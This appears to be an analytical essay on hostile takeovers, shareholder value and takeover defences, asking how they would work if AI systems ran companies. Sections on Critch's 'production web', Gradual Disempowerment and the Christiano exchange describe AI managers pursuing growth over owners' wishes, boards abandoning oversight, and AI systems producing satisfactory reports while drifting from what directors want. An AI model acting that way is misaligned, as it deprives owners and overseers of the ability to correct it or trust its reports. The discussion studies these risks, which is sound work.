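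A value-seeking bidder helps only if it wins, or if managers believe it could. Growth-seekers have reason to bid for the same companies. *Value Maximization and the Acquisition Process*, written about the takeover wave of the 1980s, calls acquisitions "often just the quickest and easiest way" for managers to extend their control. An acquisition can make a company 20 percent larger within months, which launching new products can't do.

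Mueller (1969) argued in *A Theory of Conglomerate Mergers* that growth-seekers are likely to outbid value-seekers because they discount the future less. Suppose a company will pay its owner $10 million a year forever. It is worth $100 million to a buyer who discounts at 10 percent and $125 million to one who discounts at 8 percent. Both buyers expect the same payments, and neither has miscalculated. The second is more willing to give up money now to control more of it later, as one would expect of managers who care about size.

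In the Marris example, a growth-seeker can outbid a value-seeker by using a discount rate just one percentage point lower. The value-seeker discounts at 10 percent and will pay at most 1.45 times the company's capital. The growth-seeker plans to run the company less profitably, at 5.8 percent growth, but because it discounts at 9 percent, it values the company at 1.52 times its capital and wins. Its shareholders, who still discount at 10 percent, have then paid at least 1.45 times capital for a company worth 1.16 times capital to them.

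Mueller's argument and the sliding floor are not fully consistent. A raider who is willing to pay 1.52 and wants the usual 25 percent will bid whenever the ratio falls below about 1.22, which is a tighter limit on managers than the value-seeking raider imposed. The floor slides only if growth-seeking raiders will pay no more than the company would be worth to ordinary investors under their management. If they overpay, other managers remain under threat of takeover. Either way, the company ends up with a management that grows it too fast. The case therefore gives more support to the claim that growth-seeking raiders would win than to the claim that managers would have nothing to fear.

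Growth also affects who can afford to bid. If two companies each start with $100 billion of capital, after twenty years the one that grows at the ideal 2.3 percent has about $156 billion, and the one that grows at 5.8 percent has about $307 billion. The faster-growing company has a lower valuation ratio but is still worth more in total, so it has more shares to offer as payment and more assets to borrow against. If most bidders are large existing companies, growth-seekers will come to dominate the bidding simply because they grow faster. The slower-growing company's shareholders haven't necessarily lost anything, since they received much larger dividends over those twenty years. They could have put that money into a fund that buys badly run companies, which would supply the missing bidder, but someone would have to set up the fund.

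### Companies that should shrink

Managers can also keep a company too large by refusing to close it. *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2007) models a company facing demand that fluctuates randomly but tends to fall. At some point the company should close and return its capital to shareholders, who can use it elsewhere. The managers can take some of the operating cash but none of the capital. Closing the company would end their income and give them nothing in return, so they always wait too long.

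They can't wait for ever, because shareholders might organize and throw them out. That is expensive, however, and managers need only pay enough dividends to make it not worth the trouble. An earlier draft by Lambrecht and Myers (2004) gives a formula for a simplified case in which shareholders who seize the company have to close it. Let α be the fraction of the capital that shareholders would recover after the cost of a fight, f the company's fixed costs for a year, and c what its capital could earn elsewhere in a year. Managers close the company when demand has fallen to this fraction of the level at which they should have closed it:

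(α + f/c) / (1 + f/c)

If shareholders would recover 80 percent, and fixed costs and the capital's alternative earnings are both $5 million a year, the fraction is 0.9, so managers delay closing until demand falls 10 percent below the right closing point. If shareholders would recover only half, managers delay until demand is 25 percent below it. If collective action were costless, α would be 1 and managers would close on time.

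In the model, takeovers help when the buyer profits from closing the company. A purely financial raider buys the company at exactly the right moment to close it and does so at once, because it wants only the capital. The gain to the target's shareholders overstates the benefit to the economy, since part of that gain is money the old managers would otherwise have taken.

When the hostile bidder is another company, it may not close the target as planned. Lambrecht and Myers point out in the draft that once the buyer has paid, its managers are better off if they "take the place of" the old managers and go on collecting the target's cash. The takeover then changes the managers without solving the problem. Debt can prevent this if the buyer borrows so much that it can't afford to keep the target open. The buyer's shareholders can also object that they would be paying for a closure that won't happen.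 In the model they always foresee this, and the threat of a revolt stops the deal. Real shareholders are less attentive, which is why takeovers were wanted as a check on managers.

Competition between companies can cause the opposite mistake. If two declining companies could each buy the other, one may buy early for fear of being bought first, and the target may then close while it is still worth running.

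Friendlier deals do worse in the model. In a management buyout, the managers buy the company and so share in its capital when it closes. They therefore close it sooner than they otherwise would, but still too late, because closing it ends their own income from the business. In a merger of equals, two management teams agree terms without putting the target up for auction. Neither team's incentives change, so both carry on as before. Lambrecht and Myers find that a raider could always break up such a merger with a better offer, so these delays persist only if there are no raiders. Golden parachutes, which are payments to departing managers, don't solve the problem either. One large enough to make managers close the company on time would leave shareholders worse off, so they would reject it.

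The case of the British bank NatWest shows how the threat of a takeover can put pressure on managers, and how hard it is to judge a buyer. In 1999 the Bank of Scotland made a hostile bid of £21 billion for NatWest, which responded by announcing another 1,650 job cuts, putting several businesses up for sale and promising to return the surplus capital to shareholders. The Royal Bank of Scotland took it over anyway, then continued to buy banks and agreed in 2004 to pay $10.5 billion for Charter One. Lambrecht and Myers call these "diet deals" because the buyer slims down whatever it buys, though the buyer itself keeps growing. Cutting costs after a takeover is therefore weak evidence that the new managers put shareholders first, since managers seeking growth would want the savings too.

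If AI systems ran the bidders, much would depend on what each bidder could do with the target's assets. An AI-run fund that had to return its investors' money by a fixed date would resemble the raider in the model. An AI-run manufacturer could use the target's factories and electricity supply, and would probably find a reason to keep them. The model assumes that everyone knows what every company is worth, and that managers want cash and don't particularly value growth. It supports the narrower point that new managers with the same incentives as their predecessors will make the same decisions.

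### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Critch imagines an economy of companies that expand without much regard for anyone's wishes. Software that recommends better business decisions gradually replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives, and companies that hold back on automation fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with one another, until this "production web" can operate without any outside input.

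Each company's objective is roughly to maximize production in its industry, but more exactly it is whatever training happened to leave in a large neural network that nobody can interpret. People receive plenty of cheap goods, and the workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Directors worry but can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. Antitrust law doesn't help, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

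In a faster version of the story, the main actors are decentralized autonomous organizations, programs that make deals and hold money without human managers. One of them does well on the stock market and buys controlling shares in many large property companies. It then builds free houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Neither the shareholders who sold nor the people in the houses have an obvious complaint, but control has passed from the companies' managers to a program whose goal is to produce more.

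Critch argues that competitive pressure to produce continues whoever carries out the steps, so fixing or shutting down one AI system or one company may not change the outcome. Similarly, a group of friends walking to a restaurant will get there whoever is in front, and if one of them wanders off, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up. This implies that hostile takeovers are a weak remedy, because each one fixes only one company. If competition made the old AI management expand, it will push the new one in the same direction. Critch would rather reduce the pressure itself, through arrangements that make companies compete less and cooperate more.

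*Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that companies have strange objectives. Its economic argument rests on people being both workers and customers. It puts consumer spending at around 70 percent of American output and labor's share of output at around 60 percent. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI systems do the work, wages shrink, and a growing part of what companies sell goes to other companies' AI operations. Investors have a strong incentive to encourage this, because copying an AI system costs a business far less than training another human expert.

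The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps because they own shares, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Most activity might go into things like building enormous computing facilities for purposes unrelated to people. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

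A takeover would not prevent the first of these outcomes. A company that sells cooling equipment to AI-run data centers can have an excellent valuation ratio, so a value-seeking raider would leave it alone. Whether owners also reach the second outcome depends partly on r − g, the profit that companies pay out. Shareholders who receive most of a company's profit still have money to spend as customers, even if they have no wages. If companies reinvest nearly all their profit, owning shares does not protect people. Those who own no shares would need another source of income in either case.

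### Why would a company do that to its shareholders?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Critch's post that the story skips a crucial step. He asked why any company would have the goal of maximizing production if each company's AI system is aligned with its shareholders. A system is aligned with someone to the extent that it does what that person wants. A company that served its shareholders well would also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But unlike the companies in the story, it would eventually hand the proceeds to its shareholders or spend them as the shareholders asked.

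Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't simply tell the board where things were heading. Even if competition had trapped every company, an AI system that served its owners would want human help to get out.

Critch replied that the board would have given up those meetings. At first the AI chief executive checks in regularly, and the directors correct its decisions. The check-ins slow the company down, and rivals that have dropped them move faster, so the board tells the AI system to go ahead without asking. The system may warn the directors that its decisions will drift away from what they want, and they tell it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder. The result is an outcome that none of the boards would have chosen, even though each approved every step its own company took.

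Christiano saw this as a description of misaligned AI, because a system that keeps the directors happy with each decision while moving steadily away from what they want is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch's definition of the companies' goal also holds up poorly against the objection, since the production web's profit never reaches shareholders as something they can use, as ordinary profit eventually does.

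They also disagreed about how strong the competitive pressure is. Critch expected organizations that want resources only to acquire more to beat organizations that want something else. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly, estimating that if everyone else saves 99 percent of their income and you save 95 percent, your share of the world's wealth will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. That estimate seems too pessimistic. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is nearer to a third, which helps Christiano's argument.

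Christiano is right that owners who want to keep their share of the world's wealth can do so cheaply. But the company they own may still become too small to bid for others, and a market for corporate control depends on who can bid. In the Marris example, the growth-seeker had nearly twice the capital of its rival after only twenty years. The rival shrank in relative terms because it paid its profits to shareholders, who could invest them again. The example is consistent with Christiano's claim because it measures the companies' capital, not their owners' wealth.

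Christiano's account of where growth-seeking comes from is more convincing. Competition punishes slow and inefficient companies, but it doesn't obviously reward a company for expanding when expansion is no longer profitable, and it gives an AI system that wants to serve shareholders no reason to stop paying them. The production web would arise only if the AI managers already had the wrong goals, and whether they would is an empirical question. If their goals are sound, shareholders have little need for takeovers.

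Critch is more persuasive on why nobody would correct the problem. Each board has a sensible commercial reason to check less, and a board that has stopped checking can't tell a faithful AI system from one that is only good at producing satisfactory reports. The same would be true of the bidder's board. Christiano conceded a good part of this, writing that people would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that seemed to do a good job and passed the best available audits. Commercial incentives might therefore fail to make AI systems safe enough.

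A capable growth-seeking AI system could keep a board happy quite easily. Suppose it raises the return on capital in the Marris example by two percentage points at every growth rate. The best attainable valuation ratio rises from 1.45 to about 1.74. The system can then expand the company at 6.9 percent a year and still deliver a ratio of 1.39, close to the best that human managers could have achieved. Directors who compare it with its human predecessors see little to complain about, although a fifth of the value that shareholders could have had is going into growth. A bidder with equally good AI could work out that 1.74 was possible, but shareholders who kept their shares would benefit only if the bidder intended to run the company at that ratio.

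## The case that a takeover premium does not give owners what they want

A shareholder who sells at a premium is richer than she was the day before, whoever bought her shares. This is the best argument for tolerating takeovers by growth-seeking AI managers. Critics accept that she gains from the sale, but they object that the premium doesn't reflect the takeover's other effects on her. She may also own part of the buyer, buy the company's products or live near its factory, and she still has to spend or reinvest the money.

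### Owning both companies

The company in the earlier example trades at $70 a share but would be worth $100 under good management. If a buyer pays $105 a share, plus $2.50 a share in costs, the sellers gain $35 a share. The buyer has spent $107.50 a share, so its own shareholders lose $7.50 for each share bought, even if it runs the company well. Someone who owns the same fraction of both companies, as index-fund investors roughly do, gains a net $27.50 for each share they held in the target.

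| Value of a share under the buyer | Sellers | Buyer's shareholders | Owner of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | +$35 | –$7.50 | +$27.50 |
| $72.50 | +$35 | –$35 | $0 |
| $70 | +$35 | –$37.50 | –$2.50 |
| $50 | +$35 | –$57.50 | –$22.50 |

The diversified owner gains only what the takeover adds to the company's value by changing how it is managed, minus the $2.50 in costs. A bid of $75 or $205 would leave her equally well off, because she pays the premium to herself.

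Many more people are in this position than in 1970, when the economist Milton Friedman published his defense of profit-seeking companies. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, report that in 1970 households held 80 percent of publicly traded shares and institutional investors held 16 percent. By 2017 households held 27 percent and institutions 60 percent, and institutions usually own shares in many companies.

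The argument is weaker when the buyer's money comes from investors other than the target's shareholders. Much of the equity behind the Warner purchase came from the Ellison family and investors in three Gulf states, so an index fund that sold its Warner shares bore only a small part of any overpayment. Index funds would bear more of it if most bidders were large public companies run by AI, since the funds would own shares in those companies too.

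### Selling to a buyer most owners would vote against

A takeover can also make a company more valuable in a way that most of its shareholders oppose. Hart and Zingales observe that shareholders are ordinary people who care about more than money. Some pay extra for free-range chicken or an electric car, and they might want their companies to make similar sacrifices.

Suppose a company has a million shareholders with one share each. A share is worth $100 if the company keeps human supervisors over its AI systems and $150 if it dismisses them, but dismissing them leads to accidents that do $60 of damage per share to outsiders. (The figures come from Hart and Zingales's example about pollution.) A shareholder who counts a dollar of harm to outsiders as 90 cents of harm to herself puts the damage at $54, which is more than the $50 of extra profit, so she votes to keep the supervisors. Anyone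 who counts the harm at more than about 83 cents on the dollar would do the same.

A bidder that cares only about money now offers $120 for every share and promises to buy whatever shares it receives. It announces that if it gets a majority, it will dismiss the supervisors and force out the remaining shareholders at $110. Selling is better for a shareholder whether or not the bid succeeds. If it fails, she has $120 and can buy a share back for $100, and if it succeeds, she has $120 instead of $110.

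Her concern for strangers hardly affects her decision to sell, because her sale almost certainly won't determine the outcome. If there is one chance in 10,000 that it will, the $54 counts for only about half a cent. So everyone sells, and the bidder removes the supervisors and makes $30 a share. In a vote on the same offer, she would compare a gain of $20 with damage she values at $54, and refuse. At this price, anyone who counts a dollar of harm to strangers as more than 33 cents would refuse.

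Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way takeovers push companies towards profit even when most shareholders would prefer otherwise. The bid succeeds because shareholders are under pressure to tender. The free-rider problem doesn't stop it, because the bidder threatens to force holdouts to sell at $110, so they can't count on keeping a share worth $150.

Takeovers don't correct the drift. A public-spirited bidder who wanted to bring back the supervisors at a company that had dismissed them would have to pay at least $150 a share, and each share would be worth $100 once the supervisors returned. Everyone who wants the supervisors back would rather somebody else took that loss. Hart and Zingales also consider a bidder who feels guilty about the damage in proportion to the shares she already owns. In this example, even a bidder who cared about strangers as much as herself would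 need to own more than 83 percent of the company before she would pay to bring the supervisors back.

Hart and Zingales assume a bidder who wants profit, but their argument applies to any bidder who will pay more than $100. Mueller expected bidders who want growth to outbid others. If they did, takeovers could push companies towards growth in the same way, with shareholders selling to buyers whose plans they would vote against.

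The mechanism is weaker than it used to be. Delaware law now makes it hard, if not impossible, to force out the remaining shareholders at a price well below the bid, and the poison pill in effect makes a hostile bidder win a vote first. Hart and Zingales accept both points but think some drift continues because directors and fund managers believe, wrongly in their view, that the law obliges them to maximize the share price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, adds another cause: employees and suppliers with a stake in future profits. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor and supplier, and Altman was back within days without anyone making a hostile bid.

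People seem to avoid responsibility for deciding whether to give up money for others, but this has been only lightly tested. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which half the subjects preferred not to decide whether to share some money. In another study, 10 to 25 percent of households didn't answer the door when they knew a fundraiser was coming. Neither study shows how shareholders would vote with $50 a share at stake.

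### Would a vote solve the problem?

Hart and Zingales want companies to put important policy questions to a shareholder vote. A majority could then choose between the extra $50 and keeping the supervisors. Online polls are cheap, and people who don't want to study every question could buy an index fund that promises to vote a certain way. American rules have often kept such questions off the ballot. In 1951 a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a shareholder's proposal to desegregate its buses.

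*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares shareholder voting with selling shares or boycotting products. In their model, voting produces the best outcome for society if a majority of investors are even slightly socially responsible, while selling and boycotts do so only if everyone is significantly responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, however, selling and boycotts are more effective than voting. There is some evidence that investors will vote for social goals. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales) describes a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favor of actions that may lower a company's market value.

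Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave good works to individuals and governments. Shareholders could take the extra $50 and spend it on whatever they cared about. This works well for charity, where a shareholder's dollar does as much good as the company's, but less well when the company can prevent harm for less than it would cost others to repair it. In the example, repairing $60 of damage might cost more than the $50 of extra profit, and shareholders who sold to the bidder received only $20 of that profit. Governments could require supervisors by law, but Hart and Zingales doubt that politics is efficient enough to rely on, and some goals are hard to write into a regulation.

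A more serious objection is that managers with vague goals are harder to hold to account. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers could pass off self-interest as ethics. A growth-seeking AI manager could describe almost any new factory as something its shareholders value, whereas a falling share price is hard to explain away. Votes help because the manager no longer gets to guess what shareholders want. But at an AI-run company, the AI system would probably write the question and estimate the consequences of each answer.

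Competition doesn't necessarily make shareholders less willing to do the right thing, because it can reduce the profit they give up by doing it. Suppose a company can make ten units at $5 each by a harmful method or at $10 each by a clean one. At a market price of $12, it earns $70 with the harmful method and $20 with the clean one, so choosing the clean method costs $50. If competition pushes the price down to $8, the harmful method earns $30 and the clean one loses money. The company can then avoid harm by closing and earning nothing, which costs only $30. Hart and Zingales use this example to qualify the common view that competition drives out good behavior, but they admit that their model is very simple. Avoiding harm this way also requires somebody to propose closing the company, which managers who want growth are unlikely to do.

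### Share value and shareholder value

Actions that raise the share price can leave a shareholder worse off, even if she cares only about herself. When Christiano asked how companies in the production web could lose the goal of benefiting shareholders, the engineer and AI researcher Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, questioned whether companies have that goal today. They aim to maximize the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting the people who own them. A company might raise its share price by poisoning the area where its shareholders live, or by locking in and then exploiting customers who also own its shares.

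Drexler's other example concerns rival companies in the same portfolio. Suppose company A adds $10 a share to its own value by destroying company B, whose shares were worth $30. Someone with one share in each has lost $20. But A's share price has gone up, so its managers look successful and are safer from a takeover. If they had spared B, a raider could have profited by buying A and using it to destroy B.

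An AI system that served its shareholders as people would take all of this into account, so Drexler's examples don't really answer Christiano. But they show that companies could succeed completely in training an AI manager to maximize the share price and still harm the people who own the shares.

Shareholders may want different things. The legal scholar Lynn Stout argues that no shareholder cares only about one company's share price at one moment. She compares managers who serve this imaginary shareholder to villagers who fish with dynamite. The first to try it catches more, but the whole village's catch may shrink as others follow. Grossman and Stiglitz (1977), in *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm*, imagine a single carmaker that must paint all its cars either blue or pink. Blue cars would sell better, but a shareholder who badly wants a pink car may vote for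 pink and accept a lower share price.

They also point to closed-end funds, companies that own other companies' shares and often trade for much less than those shares are worth. A manager could make the fund's owners richer by selling the shares and handing out the cash. Because this rarely happens, Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that the owners don't want it. This conclusion is too generous to the managers, who would lose their fees by closing the fund. The discount could just as easily be evidence of an agency problem.

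### Judging a bid from outside

Even a shareholder who wants only money has to decide whether $105 is a good price. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose chief executive is an AI system that learns from all its copies, including those that talk to customers and write code. Conflicts between managers and employees largely disappear because all are copies of the same system. But the conflict between managers and shareholders gets worse, since the AI managers "suddenly know everything" and shareholders still know "roughly nothing". Patel was only 25 percent sure that the essay as a whole was roughly right, but Manne had already made the basic point about human managers.

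An offer at a high premium can still be a bad deal when shareholders know little about the company. Suppose the AI managers know that a share trading at $70 is worth $130 because of a product they haven't announced. A company they control bids $105. Shareholders who accept receive a 50 percent premium over the market price but lose $25 a share. Securities law restricts such deals, but to enforce it, someone would have to discover what the managers knew.

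Shareholders could use AI systems of their own. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) suggests that owners could delegate big-picture monitoring of automated businesses to machines. A good AI adviser could read every public filing in minutes and might notice heavy spending the company hadn't explained. It could read internal records only if the company or a court allowed it. AI advisers would therefore help most where shareholders have the information but lack the time to study it.

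Patel expects profits and losses to keep AI-run companies in touch with reality. Losses should punish companies that make things nobody will buy, but a company can be profitable for decades while paying its owners little.

### How much money reaches the owners

Sellers can end up with less than $105 if the buyer pays in shares. Suppose the buyer's existing business is worth $210 for every share of the target, and it pays with new shares that have a market value of $105 instead of cash. The target's shareholders then own a third of the combined company. If the waste continues, the combined company is worth $210 plus $70, minus $2.50 in costs, and their third is worth only $92.50 because they bear part of the overpayment. They also get no cash until the company pays a dividend or they sell their shares.

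The table assumes that any company paying dividends grows at 5.8 percent a year, like the growth-seeker in the Marris example. Investors in that example require a 10 percent return, so the dividend is 4.2 percent of the share price.

| What happens to a $70 share | Cash at once | Dividend in the first year | What the owner still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bid at $105 | $105 | None | Nothing |
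| Share-for-share bid, waste continues | None | About $3.90 | Shares worth $92.50 |
| No bid, company keeps about half its profit | None | About $2.90 | A share worth $70 |
| No bid, company keeps all its profit | None | None | A share worth $70 only if investors expect a payout later |

The dividends from the share-for-share bid would take about 17 years to add up to $105. Any one owner can sell her shares sooner, but another investor has to supply the cash. In Grossman and Stiglitz's account, people today buy shares while they are working and sell them to the next generation when they retire. If AI did most of the work, the next generation would have little wage income to save. Owners as a group would then depend mainly on what companies paid out, and a high share price would be of limited use to them.

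Sellers who want to save their $105 face a related problem if every other company is also AI-run and growth-seeking. Buying existing shares only passes the cash to another investor, and buying newly issued shares puts it back into an AI-run company. The problem is smaller if investors understand what they are buying, because shares in a company that pays out too little will be cheap. A buyer can still expect to earn 10 percent on the price she pays, as in the Marris example. The losses fall on people who already owned the shares when the growth-seeking began, and on anyone who overpays because she knows almost nothing about the company.

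The strongest reply to all these worries is that people can spend cash. A seller with $105 can buy food, a house or government bonds, and no AI manager controls that money any longer. Cash bids may also help diversified owners when the buyer is wasteful. Suppose the buyer would otherwise have put its $107.50 into projects worth only $60. Without the takeover, someone who owned both companies would have $130, from the $70 target and the $60 projects. After it, she has $105 in cash and a claim on the $70 target, for a total of $175. She gains because the takeover paid out money the buyer would have wasted, even though it improved neither company.

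Owners can also demand dividends without waiting for a bid, and activist funds often press for payouts. Companies still pay out large sums during an expensive race to build AI. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *AI投资热潮未阻美股回购步伐！标普500成分股今年至今宣布回购规模达1.59万亿美元 创历史新高* (2026), puts S&P 500 companies' spending on their own shares at $825.4 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, a record for the period. Alphabet and Meta cut their buybacks to pay for AI, while banks and energy companies increased theirs. US companies also paid $186.8 billion in dividends in the second quarter (Randall, *US dividend growth hits 8.7% in Q2 as AI cash flows surge*, 2026). Investment Week's *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials* (2026) reports that technology companies were the largest source of buybacks worldwide in that quarter. People run these companies, so the figures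 are not evidence of what AI managers would do, but they show that owners can get large sums out of companies with ambitious plans for the money.

Dividends also help with Patel's information gap, since a shareholder who knows nothing about strategy can still check whether the money has arrived. She will find it harder to tell how much more the company could have paid. In the Marris example, a company with $100 billion of capital pays about $11.2 billion in the first year if its managers serve shareholders, and about $4.8 billion if they grow it at 5.8 percent a year. But the smaller dividend rises by 5.8 percent a year and the larger one by 2.3 percent. A shareholder who judged managers by how quickly her dividend was rising would prefer the ones who pursue growth, although their dividend would take about 25 years to catch up.

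## The case that boards and company law matter more than bids

A bid can discipline managers only if shareholders get the chance to accept it, and American law usually lets the target's board deny them that chance. On this view, the bidder's character is secondary, because an AI-run bidder seeking growth needs the same directors' consent as a human bidder seeking profit. Shareholders with a good board may not need a bidder, because directors can dismiss a bad manager themselves.

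### What a poison pill costs a bidder

Suppose the company from the earlier example, whose shares trade at $70, has 100 million shares and a pill with a 15 percent trigger. A hostile bidder buys 15 million shares, which sets off the pill. Every other shareholder may now buy new shares from the company for $35, half the market price. The damage to the bidder depends on how many new shares the others may buy for each share they own.

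| | Before | One new share per old share | Ten new shares per old share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 100 million | 185 million | 950 million |
| Value of a share | $70 | $53.92 | $38.68 |
| Bidder's stake | 15% | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| Value of the bidder's stake | $1,050 million | $809 million | $580 million |

With one new share per old share, the other shareholders pay the company $2.98 billion for 85 million shares. The company is then worth its original $7 billion plus that cash, spread over 185 million shares. The bidder has lost $241 million, and the other shareholders have gained the same amount. With ten new shares per old share, the bidder loses $470 million and almost all its voting power. (Both cases assume that everyone else uses the right to buy.)

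An AI-run bidder that triggered a poison pill would lose as much with a perfect estimate of the company's value as with a poor one. In practice, bidders keep their stakes below the trigger and ask the board to cancel the pill, which costs the board almost nothing. The pill is therefore no obstacle to a buyer the directors like.

Directors can adopt a poison pill without asking shareholders, and many companies keep a draft ready. In *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation* (McCormick, 2021), a court decision about an American pipeline company, the company's representatives could say little about the draft it had ready.

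### What Delaware lets a board do

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its judges have written much of the law on hostile bids. They set the main rules in 1985 and 1986.

In *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), the bidder offered cash for enough shares to win control and planned to pay the remaining shareholders in junk bonds. This pressured shareholders to tender. Unocal's board responded by offering to buy back shares from everyone except the bidder, and the Delaware Supreme Court allowed it. Under the court's test, directors must have reasonable grounds for seeing a threat to the company, and their response must be reasonable in relation to that threat.

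The court approved the poison pill later that year in *Moran v. Household International, Inc.*, although the federal securities regulator had filed a brief against it. Household had adopted its pill as a defence against future bids. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, the triggers were a purchase of 20 percent of the shares or a tender offer for 30 percent. The pill let shareholders buy the bidder's shares at half price after a merger. Boards later added the right to buy cheap shares in the target, as in the table. *Moran* also requires a board that keeps its pill during a real bid to pass the *Unocal* test.

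Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), directors who have decided to sell a company must try to get the best price and can't use their defences to help the buyer they prefer. But a hostile offer, even at a high premium, doesn't by itself trigger these duties.

The fight over Airgas showed in 2011 how far a board can go to resist a bid. Air Products, a rival industrial gas company, had spent sixteen months trying to buy Airgas and had raised its public offer from $60 to $70 a share, in cash, for every share, with the financing in place. Airgas's board thought the company was worth at least $78 and kept its poison pill. Airgas also had a staggered board. Shareholders elected only three of the nine directors each year, so a challenger needed two annual meetings to win a majority. Air Products won the first three seats, unseating Airgas's founder and chief executive, but the board promptly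 created a tenth seat and gave it to him.

Air Products' three nominees then hired their own lawyers, examined Airgas's plans and agreed with the rest of the board that $70 was too little. One of them told the board, "We have to protect the pill."

In *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.*, Chancellor William Chandler ruled for Airgas with obvious reluctance. He thought shareholders already had the information they needed and that the poison pill had served its purpose. But earlier decisions treated a low price as a threat in itself, because shareholders might sell out of ignorance or a mistaken belief about the company's value. Traders hoping for a quick profit held almost half the shares and would probably have accepted the $70 offer. A board that acts in good faith and on reasonable grounds can therefore block a bid it considers too low, even if most shareholders want to accept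 it.

Air Products had called $70 its final price, so the choice was between a low bid and no bid. The board could choose no bid because it had not put Airgas up for sale, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Use of the Airgas Poison Pill*. *Delaware Court Reaffirms the Poison Pill* (Lipton, Forrest and colleagues, 2011), co-written by the pill's inventor, Martin Lipton, quotes Chandler's remark that pills cannot have a set expiration date. In theory Air Products could have waited for the next election, but Chandler knew of no bidder that had stayed for two years and won two elections to get past this combination of defences.

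The French company Air Liquide bought Airgas in 2016 for $143 a share. Shareholders who waited did well, though one case can't show that boards are usually right to refuse.

Delaware judges have been stricter with boards that interfere with voting. In March 2020, after Williams's share price had fallen about 55 percent since January, its board adopted a one-year pill with a 5 percent trigger to keep activists away. McCormick struck it down. Directors cannot defend such a measure by arguing that shareholders would vote wrongly out of ignorance, although Chandler had let Airgas's directors make almost the same argument about shareholders selling their shares.

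Delaware's position is less secure than it was. In *Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court*, Thompson (2025) leaves open whether the court decisions, new laws and company departures since 2024 will disrupt the long-standing pattern.

### In Britain, shareholders decide

In Britain, by contrast, the Takeover Code bars directors from frustrating a bid unless shareholders approve. They can argue that the price is too low or look for a rival bidder, but they can't adopt a poison pill on their own authority. This is why NatWest's directors fought bids from two Scottish banks with promises of job cuts and cash.

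The Code has other protections against unfair bids. Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code* describes the most important one, which requires anyone who acquires 30 percent of a company's votes to offer cash for all the remaining shares. A buyer therefore can't take control with a partial purchase and leave the other shareholders with no way to sell.

Amendments to the Code that took effect on 4 February 2026 concern companies with unequal voting shares, share buybacks and disclosures before a listing, according to Davis Polk's *UK takeovers* (2025). They therefore leave the ban on blocking bids in place. HSF Kramer's *Takeover Code changes on share buybacks* notes that the new rules clarify what happens when a buyback raises a shareholder's stake above 30 percent. For example, a shareholder with 28 percent of a company reaches 30.1 percent without buying anything if the company buys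 back 7 percent of its shares from others.

British and Delaware law would each have a weakness if every bidder were AI-run. A British board that knew its shareholders disliked a bidder's plans could only advise them not to sell, and each shareholder might still sell for the cash. A Delaware board could refuse the bid on its shareholders' behalf, but it could use the same power to protect an AI manager it should have replaced.

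### Companies that nobody can take over

Some companies don't need a poison pill because their founders hold shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only about 9 percent of the shares for a majority of the votes. Davis (2026), in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, reports that almost half of technology companies that have listed since 2020 have shares with unequal votes.

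SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went further when it listed on 12 June 2026 with ordinary Class A shares and ten-vote Class B shares. Under the terms in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shareholders elect 51 percent of the directors by themselves, and certain mergers need their separate approval. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and Musk held 93.6 percent of the Class B shares before the listing. In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk calls the removal rule "not common". Founders usually rely instead on their power to replace the board.

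Musk owned 48.4 percent of SpaceX at the end of June and has held more than 82 percent of the votes since its listing, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). Buying every other share would have cost more than $950 billion at August prices, before any premium. The buyer would own most of SpaceX but could not elect any directors, because Musk would still hold a majority of the votes.

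Three days before SpaceX's listing, pension funds and other large investors objected in the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) that Class B's right to elect most of the board lasts as long as one Class B share exists. They asked SpaceX to move to equal votes at once, or within seven years if it wouldn't. They also opposed a rule, which Texas law now permits, that shareholders must own 3 percent of the company to sue on its behalf. At the $2.1 trillion value Davis gives for SpaceX's first day of trading, 3 percent was worth $63 billion.

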